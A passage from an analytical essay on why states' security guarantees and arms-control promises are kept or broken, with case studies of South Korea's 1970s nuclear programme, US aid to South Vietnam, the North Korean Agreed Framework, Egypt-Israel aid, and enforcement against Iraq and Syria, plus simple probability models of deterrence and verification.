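| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim's country | No troops | +3 |
| A few thousand US troops there | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
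| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The troops in this experiment were present but had not been attacked. Musgrave and Ward's *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) tested the effect of such attacks in two further experiments. Attacks on American troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a wish for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. In the published study, *The tripwire effect* (2023), they concluded that the effect is at best "far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

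Tomz's surveys provide some evidence to the contrary. Respondents disapproved more of a president who abandoned a threat if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. A president may also feel bound to respond regardless of public opinion, and surveys of the public can't measure that. But in the 2018 experiment, expected casualties and the chance of success had much larger effects than the presence of troops, and a force big enough to fight can improve both. This supports Reiter and Poast's advice to send enough troops to affect the outcome of the battle.

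They acknowledge that the size of a force alone is not enough. A very large American force did not deter North Vietnam, which was willing to fight a long war.

### How South Korea started and stopped a bomb programme

South Korea tried to build a nuclear bomb even though, in the 1960s, it had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted American tactical nuclear weapons and more than 50,000 American troops.

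In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to assassinate President Park Chung-hee at his residence, and North Korea captured an American naval ship, the *Pueblo*. The next year it shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The United States did not retaliate with force. Park had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, and his government believed that this would keep American troops in Korea.

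In August 1969 President Nixon told Park that the United States would not reduce its commitments. Within months he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to cut the force in Korea by half. The administration finally decided to remove about 20,000 of just over 60,000 troops by mid-1971. Park called it a "profound shock". Vice President Agnew then made matters worse by telling reporters in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years.

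South Korea set up two weapons agencies in 1970 and began a secret nuclear programme, Project 890, in 1972. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and sought a suitable reactor from Canada. Lanoszka points out that the number of American tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed stable while the troops left, which suggests the troops mattered more to Park than the weapons did.

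The link between US troop cuts and South Korea's nuclear weapons program is an inference. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, notes that South Korean records of President Park Chung Hee's decisions may not exist. North Korean attacks and Nixon's approaches to China were also alarming Seoul.

American intelligence noticed the purchases in 1974. The United States first pressed the suppliers. Canada made its reactor sale conditional on South Korea ratifying the NPT, which South Korea did in April 1975, and France said it would not object to cancelling the plant contract if its company was compensated. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach to Park's government.

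The South Koreans resisted at first. In September 1975 their acting foreign minister said the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. The next month their ambassador in Washington argued that it was too small to produce material for weapons. An American official replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, and the ambassador admitted that the point was "devastating".

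Washington also threatened to break the alliance, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Seoul eventually gave up the reprocessing contract and accepted a cooperative nuclear research programme with the United States.

Lanoszka asks how the United States could stop South Korea's nuclear programme by threatening to abandon the country, when fear of abandonment was the reason the programme began. The threat may have worked because it came with an assurance, since Park had reason to give up the bomb only if he believed the Americans would then stay. Lanoszka gives more weight to economic and technological pressure. South Korea depended on foreign reactors, fuel and aid, and Washington could threaten to cut these off without making the country feel less safe from the North.

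The settlement was soon in trouble. Jimmy Carter had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea, and after he took office in 1977, suspicions of a weapons programme returned. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea was already under it. Carter eventually dropped his plan, but in the early 1980s South Korean scientists carried out plutonium research that breached safeguards.

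### Whether guarantees slow the spread of nuclear weapons

About thirty states have at least considered building nuclear weapons since 1945, by Lanoszka's count, and more than half of them were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of the fourteen NATO members other than the United States had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. But most of the American allies that considered a bomb never built one, so these totals are consistent both with guarantees failing to reassure allies and with guarantees eventually working.

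Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical study of many countries with a history of the South Korean case. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce protected states' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, explain that Bleek and Lorber used better data than earlier studies, traced the reasons for those studies' conflicting results, and found that states with nuclear guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb.

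Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data. Suppose that without a guarantee, threatened states would seek the bomb 40 per cent of the time and safe states 5 per cent, and that a guarantee halves the rate for threatened states. If the guarantor protects every threatened state and no safe ones, 20 per cent of protected states will seek the bomb, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. A researcher who ignored the difference in danger would conclude that guarantees cause proliferation.

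The bias can also make guarantees look more effective than they are, because a guarantor may refuse to protect a state that wants nuclear weapons, or may require it to renounce them first. When a guarantee does prevent a nuclear programme, it may do so because the guarantor can threaten to withdraw its protection.

Another weakness is that, as Sukin objects, earlier quantitative studies have used formal defence pacts as a stand-in for guarantees. South Korea had the same pact before and after 1971, so this measure would miss the change that apparently mattered most to Park. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the variables that researchers have used to explain the spread of nuclear weapons and found that few explain it well and even fewer help to predict it.

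Sukin also thinks that a guarantee can be too credible. In 2021 she asked 1,233 people in Britain about a hypothetical Russian attack on a NATO member, varying how credible the American guarantee was. More credible guarantees increased both fear that the United States would draw Britain into a conflict and support for spending more on British nuclear forces. Britain already has nuclear weapons, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether a non-nuclear ally would start a weapons programme. But British ministers also worried about being drawn into a conflict in the 1950s, when some wanted thermonuclear weapons partly to gain influence over an impatient American government.

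Guarantees probably help on average, as the statistics suggest, but we cannot tell from the statistics by how much. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) finds that only very powerful states and weak states without "ironclad" guarantees have decided that the bomb was essential to their security. It is hard for a guarantor to know in advance what its ally will regard as ironclad.

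Japan's debate over the NPT was partly about how long American protection would last. Critics in the ruling party objected to forgoing nuclear weapons for 25 years when the United States could end the alliance at one year's notice. In April 1975 the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, went to Washington and obtained a new statement that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. The most hawkish members of parliament were unconvinced, but Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976.

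### Doubts about the American umbrella now

Dalton (2026) reports that some officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again promoting "friendly" proliferation, the idea that it might not be so bad if an American ally had the bomb. According to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, South Korean conservatives had campaigned for nuclear weapons for over a decade before President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke in 2023 of his country's capacity to build them.

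The United States responded that April with the Washington Declaration, a version of the old bargain. Washington agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. In CSIS's view, the declaration calmed the debate but did not end it.

CSIS's *Why Trump’s Retreat from US Allies Could Have Nuclear Consequences* warns that the United States is planning to withdraw forces from allied territory while regional threats grow, the same combination that preceded Project 890. The Pentagon's January 2026 National Defense Strategy described South Korea as able to take primary responsibility for deterring the North, with more limited American support. That may be true of the conventional balance, since South Korea is far richer and better armed than it was in 1970. But if Lanoszka is right that allies judge the nuclear promise largely by the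 troops, Washington cannot withdraw troops without casting doubt on that promise.

European governments have looked to France and Britain. In March 2025 President Macron opened a debate on using the French deterrent to protect other European countries. In the Northwood Declaration that July, Britain and France said that their nuclear forces would remain independent but could be coordinated, and that both countries would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. Kennedy's question to de Gaulle applies to this arrangement too. Poland, whose capital is much further from Paris than the Rhine is, would have to believe that a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw.

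With American help, South Korea has moved closer to being able to build a nuclear weapon. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process leading to uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel for peaceful purposes. Fifty years earlier, it had threatened the alliance to stop South Korea from getting a reprocessing plant. With its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, South Korea would need less time to build a bomb if it ever stopped believing in the nuclear umbrella.

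## Promises that depended on money a legislature had to vote

An American president can promise another country aid, but only Congress can provide the money, and it usually does so one year at a time. By the time of the first vote, the protected state may already have disarmed, signed a peace agreement or seen the guarantor's troops leave. If Congress then refuses to pay, that state can rarely recover what it gave up. The problem is milder in parliamentary systems, where a government that cannot pass its budget usually falls.

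When a promise needs yearly funding, the earlier condition for keeping it, V + R ≥ C, has to hold for the legislature as well as the president. R is probably smaller for legislators, because they did not make the promise and may never have read it.

Even if Congress is likely to fund a promise in any single year, it may fall short at least once over a decade. If it has a 90 per cent chance of paying in full each year, and each vote is independent, the chance of ten full payments in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Real votes are not independent, since a Congress that paid last year will probably pay again, so the true odds are better.

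### South Vietnam, 1972 to 1975

In late 1972 the United States was negotiating its withdrawal from the Vietnam War. The draft agreement allowed North Vietnamese troops to stay in the South. *The Paris Peace Accords to Black April* (Kort, 2017) puts their number at more than 150,000. Nguyen Van Thieu, the South Vietnamese president, thought letting them stay would destroy his country and refused to sign.

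President Nixon wrote private letters to persuade South Vietnam's President Thieu to accept the peace agreement. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* (1975) includes one from 14 November 1972, in which Nixon gave his "absolute assurance" that he intended "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the agreement. He added that he would need public support to do this effectively. In the *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu* (1973), dated 5 January, he promised continued aid and said the United States would "respond with full force" to a violation. He also threatened to settle without Thieu, who gave in. The parties signed the Paris Peace Accords on 27 January 1973, and the last American forces left in March.

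North Vietnam was already sending tanks and troops south. According to *No Peace in Indochina*, an official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes on the supply routes. Nixon approved the planning but postponed the strikes indefinitely on 21 March, the day his lawyer warned him that the Watergate scandal was "a cancer" close to the presidency. American aircraft bombed elsewhere in Laos and Cambodia that spring but never struck the routes into South Vietnam, although no law yet prevented Nixon from ordering such strikes.

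Nixon vetoed Congress's first attempt to cut off money for bombing Cambodia and Laos, so Congress attached a ban to bills he needed to keep the government running. He managed only to delay the ban until 15 August 1973, after which no American money could support combat in or over either part of Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations* explains that Congress meant to stop Nixon from bombing or sending troops back if North Vietnam violated the ceasefire, as he had promised Thieu he would. The White House did not acknowledge Nixon's private letters to Thieu until April 1975. It then argued that Nixon had said much the same in public, and that the 1973 law had ruled out a military response.

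The other half of the promise, continued aid, depended on yearly votes. Fiscal year 1974 ran from July 1973 to June 1974.

| Military aid | Administration's request | Congress's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 1974, with Laos | $2.1 billion, later cut to $1.6 billion | $900 million in new money, with a ceiling of $1.126 billion on all spending |
| Higher ceiling for 1974, with Laos | $474 million more | Refused in the House, 177 to 154 |
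| Fiscal year 1975 | $1.45 billion | $700 million |
| Extra aid, January 1975 | $300 million | Not approved |
| Emergency aid, April 1975 | $722 million | Not approved |

Oil prices and inflation made the cuts deeper. Kort reports that $700 million would buy only a fifth of the material South Vietnam had received in previous years. General John Murray, who managed the aid in Saigon, advised that it would be enough to defend only the capital and the Mekong Delta. Murray wanted to urge the South Vietnamese to conserve supplies. The American ambassador, Graham Martin, feared the shock to their leaders and stopped him from explaining the wider problem, so the South Vietnamese kept using supplies at the normal rate. On the day he took office in August 1974, President Ford assured Thieu that existing commitments "will be fully honored in my administration".

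North Vietnam's leaders had not expected to win before 1976. Their offensive in early 1975 met so little effective resistance that they sped up their plans, and Saigon fell on 30 April. According to Time's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam*, officials in Washington said privately that Ford's $722 million request was partly meant to sustain South Vietnamese confidence, because they feared for the Americans still in the country if Saigon felt abandoned.

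### Whether more money would have saved South Vietnam

Jespersen (2002), in *Kissinger, Ford, and Congress*, argues that it would not. South Vietnam received or was due about $4 billion over fiscal years 1973 to 1975, on top of roughly $1 billion in equipment the United States had rushed in around the end of 1972. On paper it had the world's fourth-largest army and fourth-largest air force. More than 200,000 of its soldiers deserted in 1974, and Congress did not settle on the $700 million figure until late September, so the cut cannot explain most of the desertions. Jespersen also blames inflation, corruption and a government that never gained much legitimacy.

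Hughes, who worked on Nixon's White House tapes, says in *The Myth That Congress Cut Off Funding for South Vietnam* that Nixon and Kissinger privately expected the settlement to fail and wanted only a "decent interval" before the South collapsed. If so, the promise to Thieu was never sincere.

The historians on the other side, whose case Kort sets out, think South Vietnam's army could have held with steady American support. They point to the weapons the Soviet Union and China kept sending to the North. The evidence on that aid conflicts. The OSD Historical Office reports that total deliveries rose from 2.8 million tons in 1973 to 3.5 million in 1974, whereas Jespersen cites studies showing that aid fell. Both could be right if the extra tonnage was mostly food and other civilian goods.

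Robert Turner, a former Senate aide who replied to Hughes, thinks the ban on combat did more harm than the aid cuts. He seems to be right. In December 1973 a senior Pentagon analyst advised that the South might not survive a large attack without American air support on the scale of 1972. More ammunition might have bought time but could not have replaced the bombers. But Nixon was already failing to keep his promise before Congress banned combat, because he had declined to bomb the supply routes while he still could.

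### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022), the crisis over this programme lasted 18 months. It ended when the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze the three reactors and the plant that extracted plutonium from their fuel, let international inspectors monitor the freeze, and remain in the NPT. It would dismantle the reactors and the plant once it had replacement reactors.

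NTI lists what North Korea was to get in return:

- two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, by 2003
- 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was finished
- formal American assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons

The United States also agreed to reduce barriers to trade and move towards diplomatic relations.

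Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* required North Korea to begin the freeze once it received American assurances about the reactors and the oil, long before it received the reactors themselves. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), signed the day before the agreement was signed, Clinton promised Kim Jong Il that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange both. If the arrangements failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would try to provide the reactors and the oil from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Republicans won control of both houses of Congress less than three weeks later.

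The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to carry out the deal. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay almost the whole cost of the reactors, which KEDO's backers estimated at $4.6 billion. The United States was mainly responsible for making sure the oil arrived. In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year and other countries to pay the rest.

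That was unlikely to be enough. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says that 1.9 million tons of oil had cost about $222 million by July 1999. At that price, about $117 a ton, 500,000 tons a year would cost around $58 million. Other countries would have had to reliably contribute at least half of that, and few of them had any interest in helping the country receiving the oil.

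Foreign donors gave less than U.S. officials had expected. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998) records a hearing on the shortfall. Nearly nine months into the delivery year, KEDO had supplied 152,000 of the 500,000 tons of oil due that year, and it was in debt by $38 million or $47 million, depending on the witness. The subcommittee's chairman, Craig Thomas, believed that Congress had voted every dollar the administration had requested for oil. He suspected that officials had asked for too little because they had promised a low figure and feared a hostile reception. A State Department official, Rust Deming, conceded that they had been "overly optimistic" about foreign donors. Congress had not refused to pay, but the prospect of a refusal apparently kept the administration from asking for more.

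North Korea protested, began maintenance work at the plutonium plant, and warned that the consequences would be "unpredictably serious" if Washington offered more "empty words". The oil mattered to North Korea because 500,000 tons was 45 per cent of the heavy fuel oil it needed in 1996, according to an estimate cited by GAO.

Deliveries had nearly caught up by the end of July 1999, when North Korea had received 1.9 million of the roughly 2 million tons scheduled. The Arms Control Association notes that North Korea helped delay the deliveries in one year when KEDO missed the deadline.

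The reactors fell much further behind. North Korea at first objected to a South Korean design. In 1996 a North Korean submarine landed commandos in South Korea, and in 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan. Each incident delayed work or funding. Builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing both reactors.

### Enrichment and collapse

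By then North Korea had found another route to a bomb. In the late 1990s it obtained centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang and reported that the officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having made the admission. American intelligence agencies became less sure how far the programme had got, but in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges.

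KEDO's board suspended the oil shipments in November 2002. In December North Korea removed the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, because in 1993 it had suspended an earlier withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended.

The response was slow. The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed it in April without taking action, partly because China opposed pressure on North Korea. NPT members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. Six-country talks began that August, while North Korea extracted plutonium from the fuel rods that had been under seal. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. KEDO had abandoned the reactors a few months earlier,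 after its members had spent about $1.5 billion on them.

### Who defaulted first

North Korea cites the late oil and the reactors that fell years behind schedule. It also says that Washington kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000 and never gave the formal nuclear assurance in a form North Korea accepted. In 2002 President Bush placed the country in an "axis of evil", and a leaked Pentagon review listed it among possible targets for nuclear weapons. In North Korea's view, the oil cut-off in November 2002 ended an agreement that the United States had never properly carried out.

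In the American account, North Korea broke the agreement by enriching uranium in secret. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. American officials could also say that the oil arrived, though late, and that 2003 was only a target date for the reactors.

The oil shortfalls probably came first, since they began in the agreement's first years. But the enrichment programme was a far more serious breach, because a secret enrichment plant would have defeated the purpose of the deal, while KEDO could make up a late oil shipment the following year. North Korea may have wanted insurance in case the Americans failed to deliver, or it may never have intended to give up the bomb, and the known facts fit either explanation.

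Stopping the oil to punish the breach also endangered the plutonium freeze at Yongbyon, which was still in place after eight years. Without the oil, North Korea had little reason to maintain the freeze, and the plutonium at Yongbyon offered a much quicker route to a weapon than enrichment did.

### Why Egypt and Israel kept getting paid

Congress has funded the American commitments around the Egyptian-Israeli peace for more than four decades. Under the treaty of March 1979, Israel agreed to return the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in stages by April 1982. Congress approved a $4.8 billion package for the two countries that July, mostly in loans to buy weapons. It included $800 million towards two air bases in southern Israel, to replace those Israel was giving up in Sinai. Egypt has received about $1.3 billion a year in military aid since 1987. The United States promised Israel $38 billion over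 ten years in their current memorandum, signed in 2016.

That memorandum depends on yearly votes just as Clinton's letter did, so its legal form cannot explain the difference. Congress wanted to pay because Israel had strong support in both parties and Egypt had recently left the Soviet camp. Much of the money also went to American arms manufacturers, who had reason to lobby for more. KEDO's oil had no such backers, because it went to an enemy and few American companies would have lost business if the shipments had stopped.

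The different treatment was already visible in October 1973, when Nixon attached a $200 million request for Cambodia to his request for $2.2 billion in emergency aid for Israel. The OSD Historical Office says that combining the two helped the Cambodian aid pass. The same Congress was cutting aid to South Vietnam.

The peace also lasted, so Congress was paying to preserve a success, while aid to South Vietnam had gone to a war that seemed to have no end. Even so, Congress has tied part of Egypt's aid to human rights, and President Obama held back some weapons for more than a year after the Egyptian army seized power in 2013.

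Israel would probably have received large sums without the treaty, as it did before 1979. The case therefore shows that a promise funded by yearly votes can be reliable when the legislature has its own reasons to value the recipient. It is a less useful precedent for a state that Congress dislikes.

### Ways to secure the money

A multi-year appropriation provides several years' money in one vote, so the next Congress does not have to approve it again. But a later Congress can still cancel whatever remains unspent, or limit how much of it can be spent. The 1974 ceiling for South Vietnam and Laos also applied to money carried over from the year before, which made up $416.8 million of the $826.5 million that the Pentagon had committed under it by the middle of the fiscal year. A president can also withhold money that Congress has already voted, as President Trump did in August 2025 with $4.9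 billion in foreign aid, by asking to cancel it so late in the fiscal year that it would expire while the request was pending. Multi-year funding is barely available for troops, because the US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years.

Escrow removes the money from the guarantor's control. A third party holds it and releases it when the recipient has done its part. The United States and Iran used escrow to end the hostage crisis in January 1981. Washington transferred almost $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets to an Algerian account at the Bank of England, and the bank released the money once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

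A similar account could have covered North Korea's oil. At the average price implied by GAO's figures, all the oil due by October 2003 would have cost about $485 million. The United States eventually provided more than $400 million in energy aid under the agreement. Congress would still have had to approve the whole sum at the start, which might have killed the deal, but North Korea would have learned of Congress's decision before freezing its reactors.

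Escrow also works only if the guarantor cannot control the holder. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move to banks in Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. Iran released the prisoners, but after Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said that they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money.

A recipient can instead insist on receiving the promised aid before it disarms. A legislature cannot take back oil that has already been burned, but it can refuse to fund maintenance of equipment that has already been delivered. In late 1972 the United States delivered more than 105,000 pieces of equipment to South Vietnam in under two months. Much of it did not suit South Vietnam's forces and went straight into storage, and the rest needed spare parts and fuel that Congress had to fund every year. Early delivery also shifts the risk to the guarantor,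 since the recipient can take the aid and keep its weapons.

Matched steps divide that risk. Each side does a little and checks that the other has done the same before continuing, so neither can lose much at once. The Agreed Framework used this method for its later stages. KEDO would not deliver the main nuclear components until North Korea had satisfied inspectors about its past plutonium production. But a delay in building the reactors could also delay the inspections, as GAO pointed out in 1998. Matched steps also cover only scheduled activities, and the schedule did not include North Korea's centrifuges.

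The Sinai withdrawal combined staged steps with early payment. Israel withdrew over three years, and its new air bases were ready for use by the time it left the last of the territory. After that, a refusal by Congress could have deprived Israel of future aid but not of the bases.

These methods all work better for money and goods than for a promise to fight. Thieu could have asked for ammunition in advance, but the United States could not have placed air strikes in escrow.

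## How states have responded when arms agreements were broken

Arms negotiators tend to concentrate on how to catch a state that cheats. In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?", an article about how the other parties would respond after detecting a violation. He argued that inspection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Roberts (2001) found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except where the violating government had fallen.

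Iklé expected the reaction to a violation to be weak. He thought the public around the world would soon forget it, and that the injured country might not want to jeopardise policies it cared about more than one past evasion. He also saw that restoring the earlier military balance would not be enough. If the worst that can happen to a cheat is that its rivals resume arming, it loses nothing by trying, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier formula for the challenger's threshold, the penalty L is then zero, so only punishment that was certain to follow would deter. Iklé concluded that the other parties had to be visibly ready to go further, and to accept higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

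### Four steps from violation to penalty

A violator suffers a penalty only if the other parties get through four steps:

1. Detect: someone notices the forbidden activity.
2. Attribute: the parties agree that it broke the rules and who was responsible.
3. Decide: the governments able to respond choose to do so.
4. Penalise: they carry out the response and keep it up long enough to hurt.

Suppose the parties have a 0.9 chance of detecting a violation, a 0.7 chance of then agreeing on attribution, and a 0.5 chance of then deciding to act. The chance that they decide to act on a given violation is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32. If only four in five of those decisions lead to a penalty that hurts the violator, the chance of such a penalty is about 0.25.

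Either figure would deter the challenger with little to gain, whose threshold was 0.20, but not the one expecting a very large prize, whose threshold was 0.91. Better inspection would help less than making a decision more likely. Perfect detection would raise the 0.32 only to 0.35, while increasing the chance of a decision from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.57. To reach 0.91, the parties would need a chance of about 0.97 at each of the first three steps.

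When a violation continues for years, the parties have several chances to respond, but governments that decline to act one year usually have the same reasons the next. The chance that they act within three years is therefore probably lower than the 69 per cent implied by an independent 0.32 chance each year.

Other states may not have three years in any case, because the penalty has to take effect before breakout. If a state needs 12 months to build a forbidden weapon, and the others take two months to notice, three to agree on what they have seen, two to choose sanctions and another 12 to make the sanctions hurt, the penalty will take effect seven months too late. Military strikes are much faster, which is one reason governments turn to them when breakout is close.

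Responses to violations usually fail at the decision to act. Roberts points out that cheating rarely threatens every party equally. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members showed little in restoring Iraq's. Disputes over attribution can hide the same reluctance. Other governments became wary because of weak American accusations, such as the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts suspects that these governments also found it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

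### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a commission, UNSCOM, to work with the IAEA to inspect and destroy them. Enforcers have seldom had such favourable conditions. Iraq had just lost a war, the Council's permanent members agreed on the goal, and sanctions were already in place. The sanctions would continue until the Council agreed to lift them, which the United States or Britain could veto, so no new vote was needed to keep punishing Iraq.

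The inspectors destroyed a great deal, but Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Iraq also blocked visits to sensitive sites. The sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis and lost support abroad. According to Roberts, some permanent members of the UN Security Council began to care more about resuming oil trade with Iraq than about eliminating its weapons. Russia grew closer to Iraq, and China disliked interfering in another country's affairs.

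In early 1998 Iraq refused to open Saddam's palaces to inspectors, and the UN Security Council was too divided to back military action. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise in Baghdad. When Iraq stopped cooperating again later that year, it alienated even its supporters on the Council. The inspectors left in December, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. This penalty for obstructing inspections ended them for almost four years. By early 2001 the Council had set up a successor to UNSCOM that had not yet sent anyone to Iraq, and more and more countries were evading the sanctions.

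The rule that kept the sanctions in place also made it hard to believe that compliance would be rewarded. American leaders hinted that they would not let the sanctions end while Saddam remained in power, even if UNSCOM found no banned weapons. The chance of punishment despite compliance (q in the earlier notation) was close to 1, so Iraq could gain very little by disarming.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 largely over weapons that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that American intelligence agencies had based their conclusion that Iraq still had these weapons almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was so good at concealment that a lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

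### Why a state with nothing to hide may block inspectors

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam obstructed weapons inspectors because he was afraid of what they would learn besides the fact that Iraq had no weapons. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

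Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they built a model of it. One state could secretly arm, and the other can reward it for not doing so. In any period a secret effort has a chance λ of succeeding, after which everyone knows about it. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring catches it with probability τ. Let S be the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, T the gain from having the weapon, and k the cost of trying to build it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal can prevent cheating if

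[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λT − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, and the right side is the temptation. With λ = 0.1, S = 10, T = 60 and k = 1, monitoring must catch at least 44 per cent of unfinished efforts. If the weapon is worth 90 instead of 60, the minimum rises to 78 per cent.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because beyond some level of openness the inspecting state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces to exploit them, than keep the deal. If that level is 60 per cent, a deal is possible when the weapon is worth 60 but not when it is worth 90. At 90, inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would be too dangerous for the other.

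Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, even if cheating were fast and the response slow. A state that detects cheating at once is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and until then both sides save the cost of an arms race. This makes the time test less strict, but it depends on the agreement not weakening the other side's ability to respond. A state that had dismantled its own programme under the deal would start its response further behind.

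The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly good. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because it had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against German attack. Ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how few forces Britain had to do this, which would have made the guarantee less believable.

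In the early 1980s, Washington proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty used narrower checks. At one production site, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

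A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off in principle, but UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral and the CIA infiltrated it. Satellites and other forms of outside monitoring reduce the need for inspectors, as they did for the American-Soviet missile limits of 1972. Data centres would probably be a mixed case, because they are large and hard to hide, but permitted and forbidden computations can run on the same chips, and a building that trains AI models may also hold commercial or military secrets.

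### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria's government acknowledged in July 2012, during the country's civil war, that it had chemical weapons. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but it was a party to a 1925 agreement against using them. In August President Obama warned that moving or using the weapons would cross "a red line" and change his calculations about intervening, but he did not say how he would respond. After small chemical attacks in the spring of 2013, he promised the rebels more military support.

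On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other counts were lower. UN inspectors who were already in Syria confirmed the use of sarin, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, while Russia blamed the rebels.

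Legislators in Britain and the United States then resisted military strikes. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a motion that could have led to British strikes. Two days later Obama asked Congress to approve American strikes, and it seemed likely to refuse. Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead, and by 14 September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Convention, and by June 2014 international inspectors had overseen the removal of its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes.

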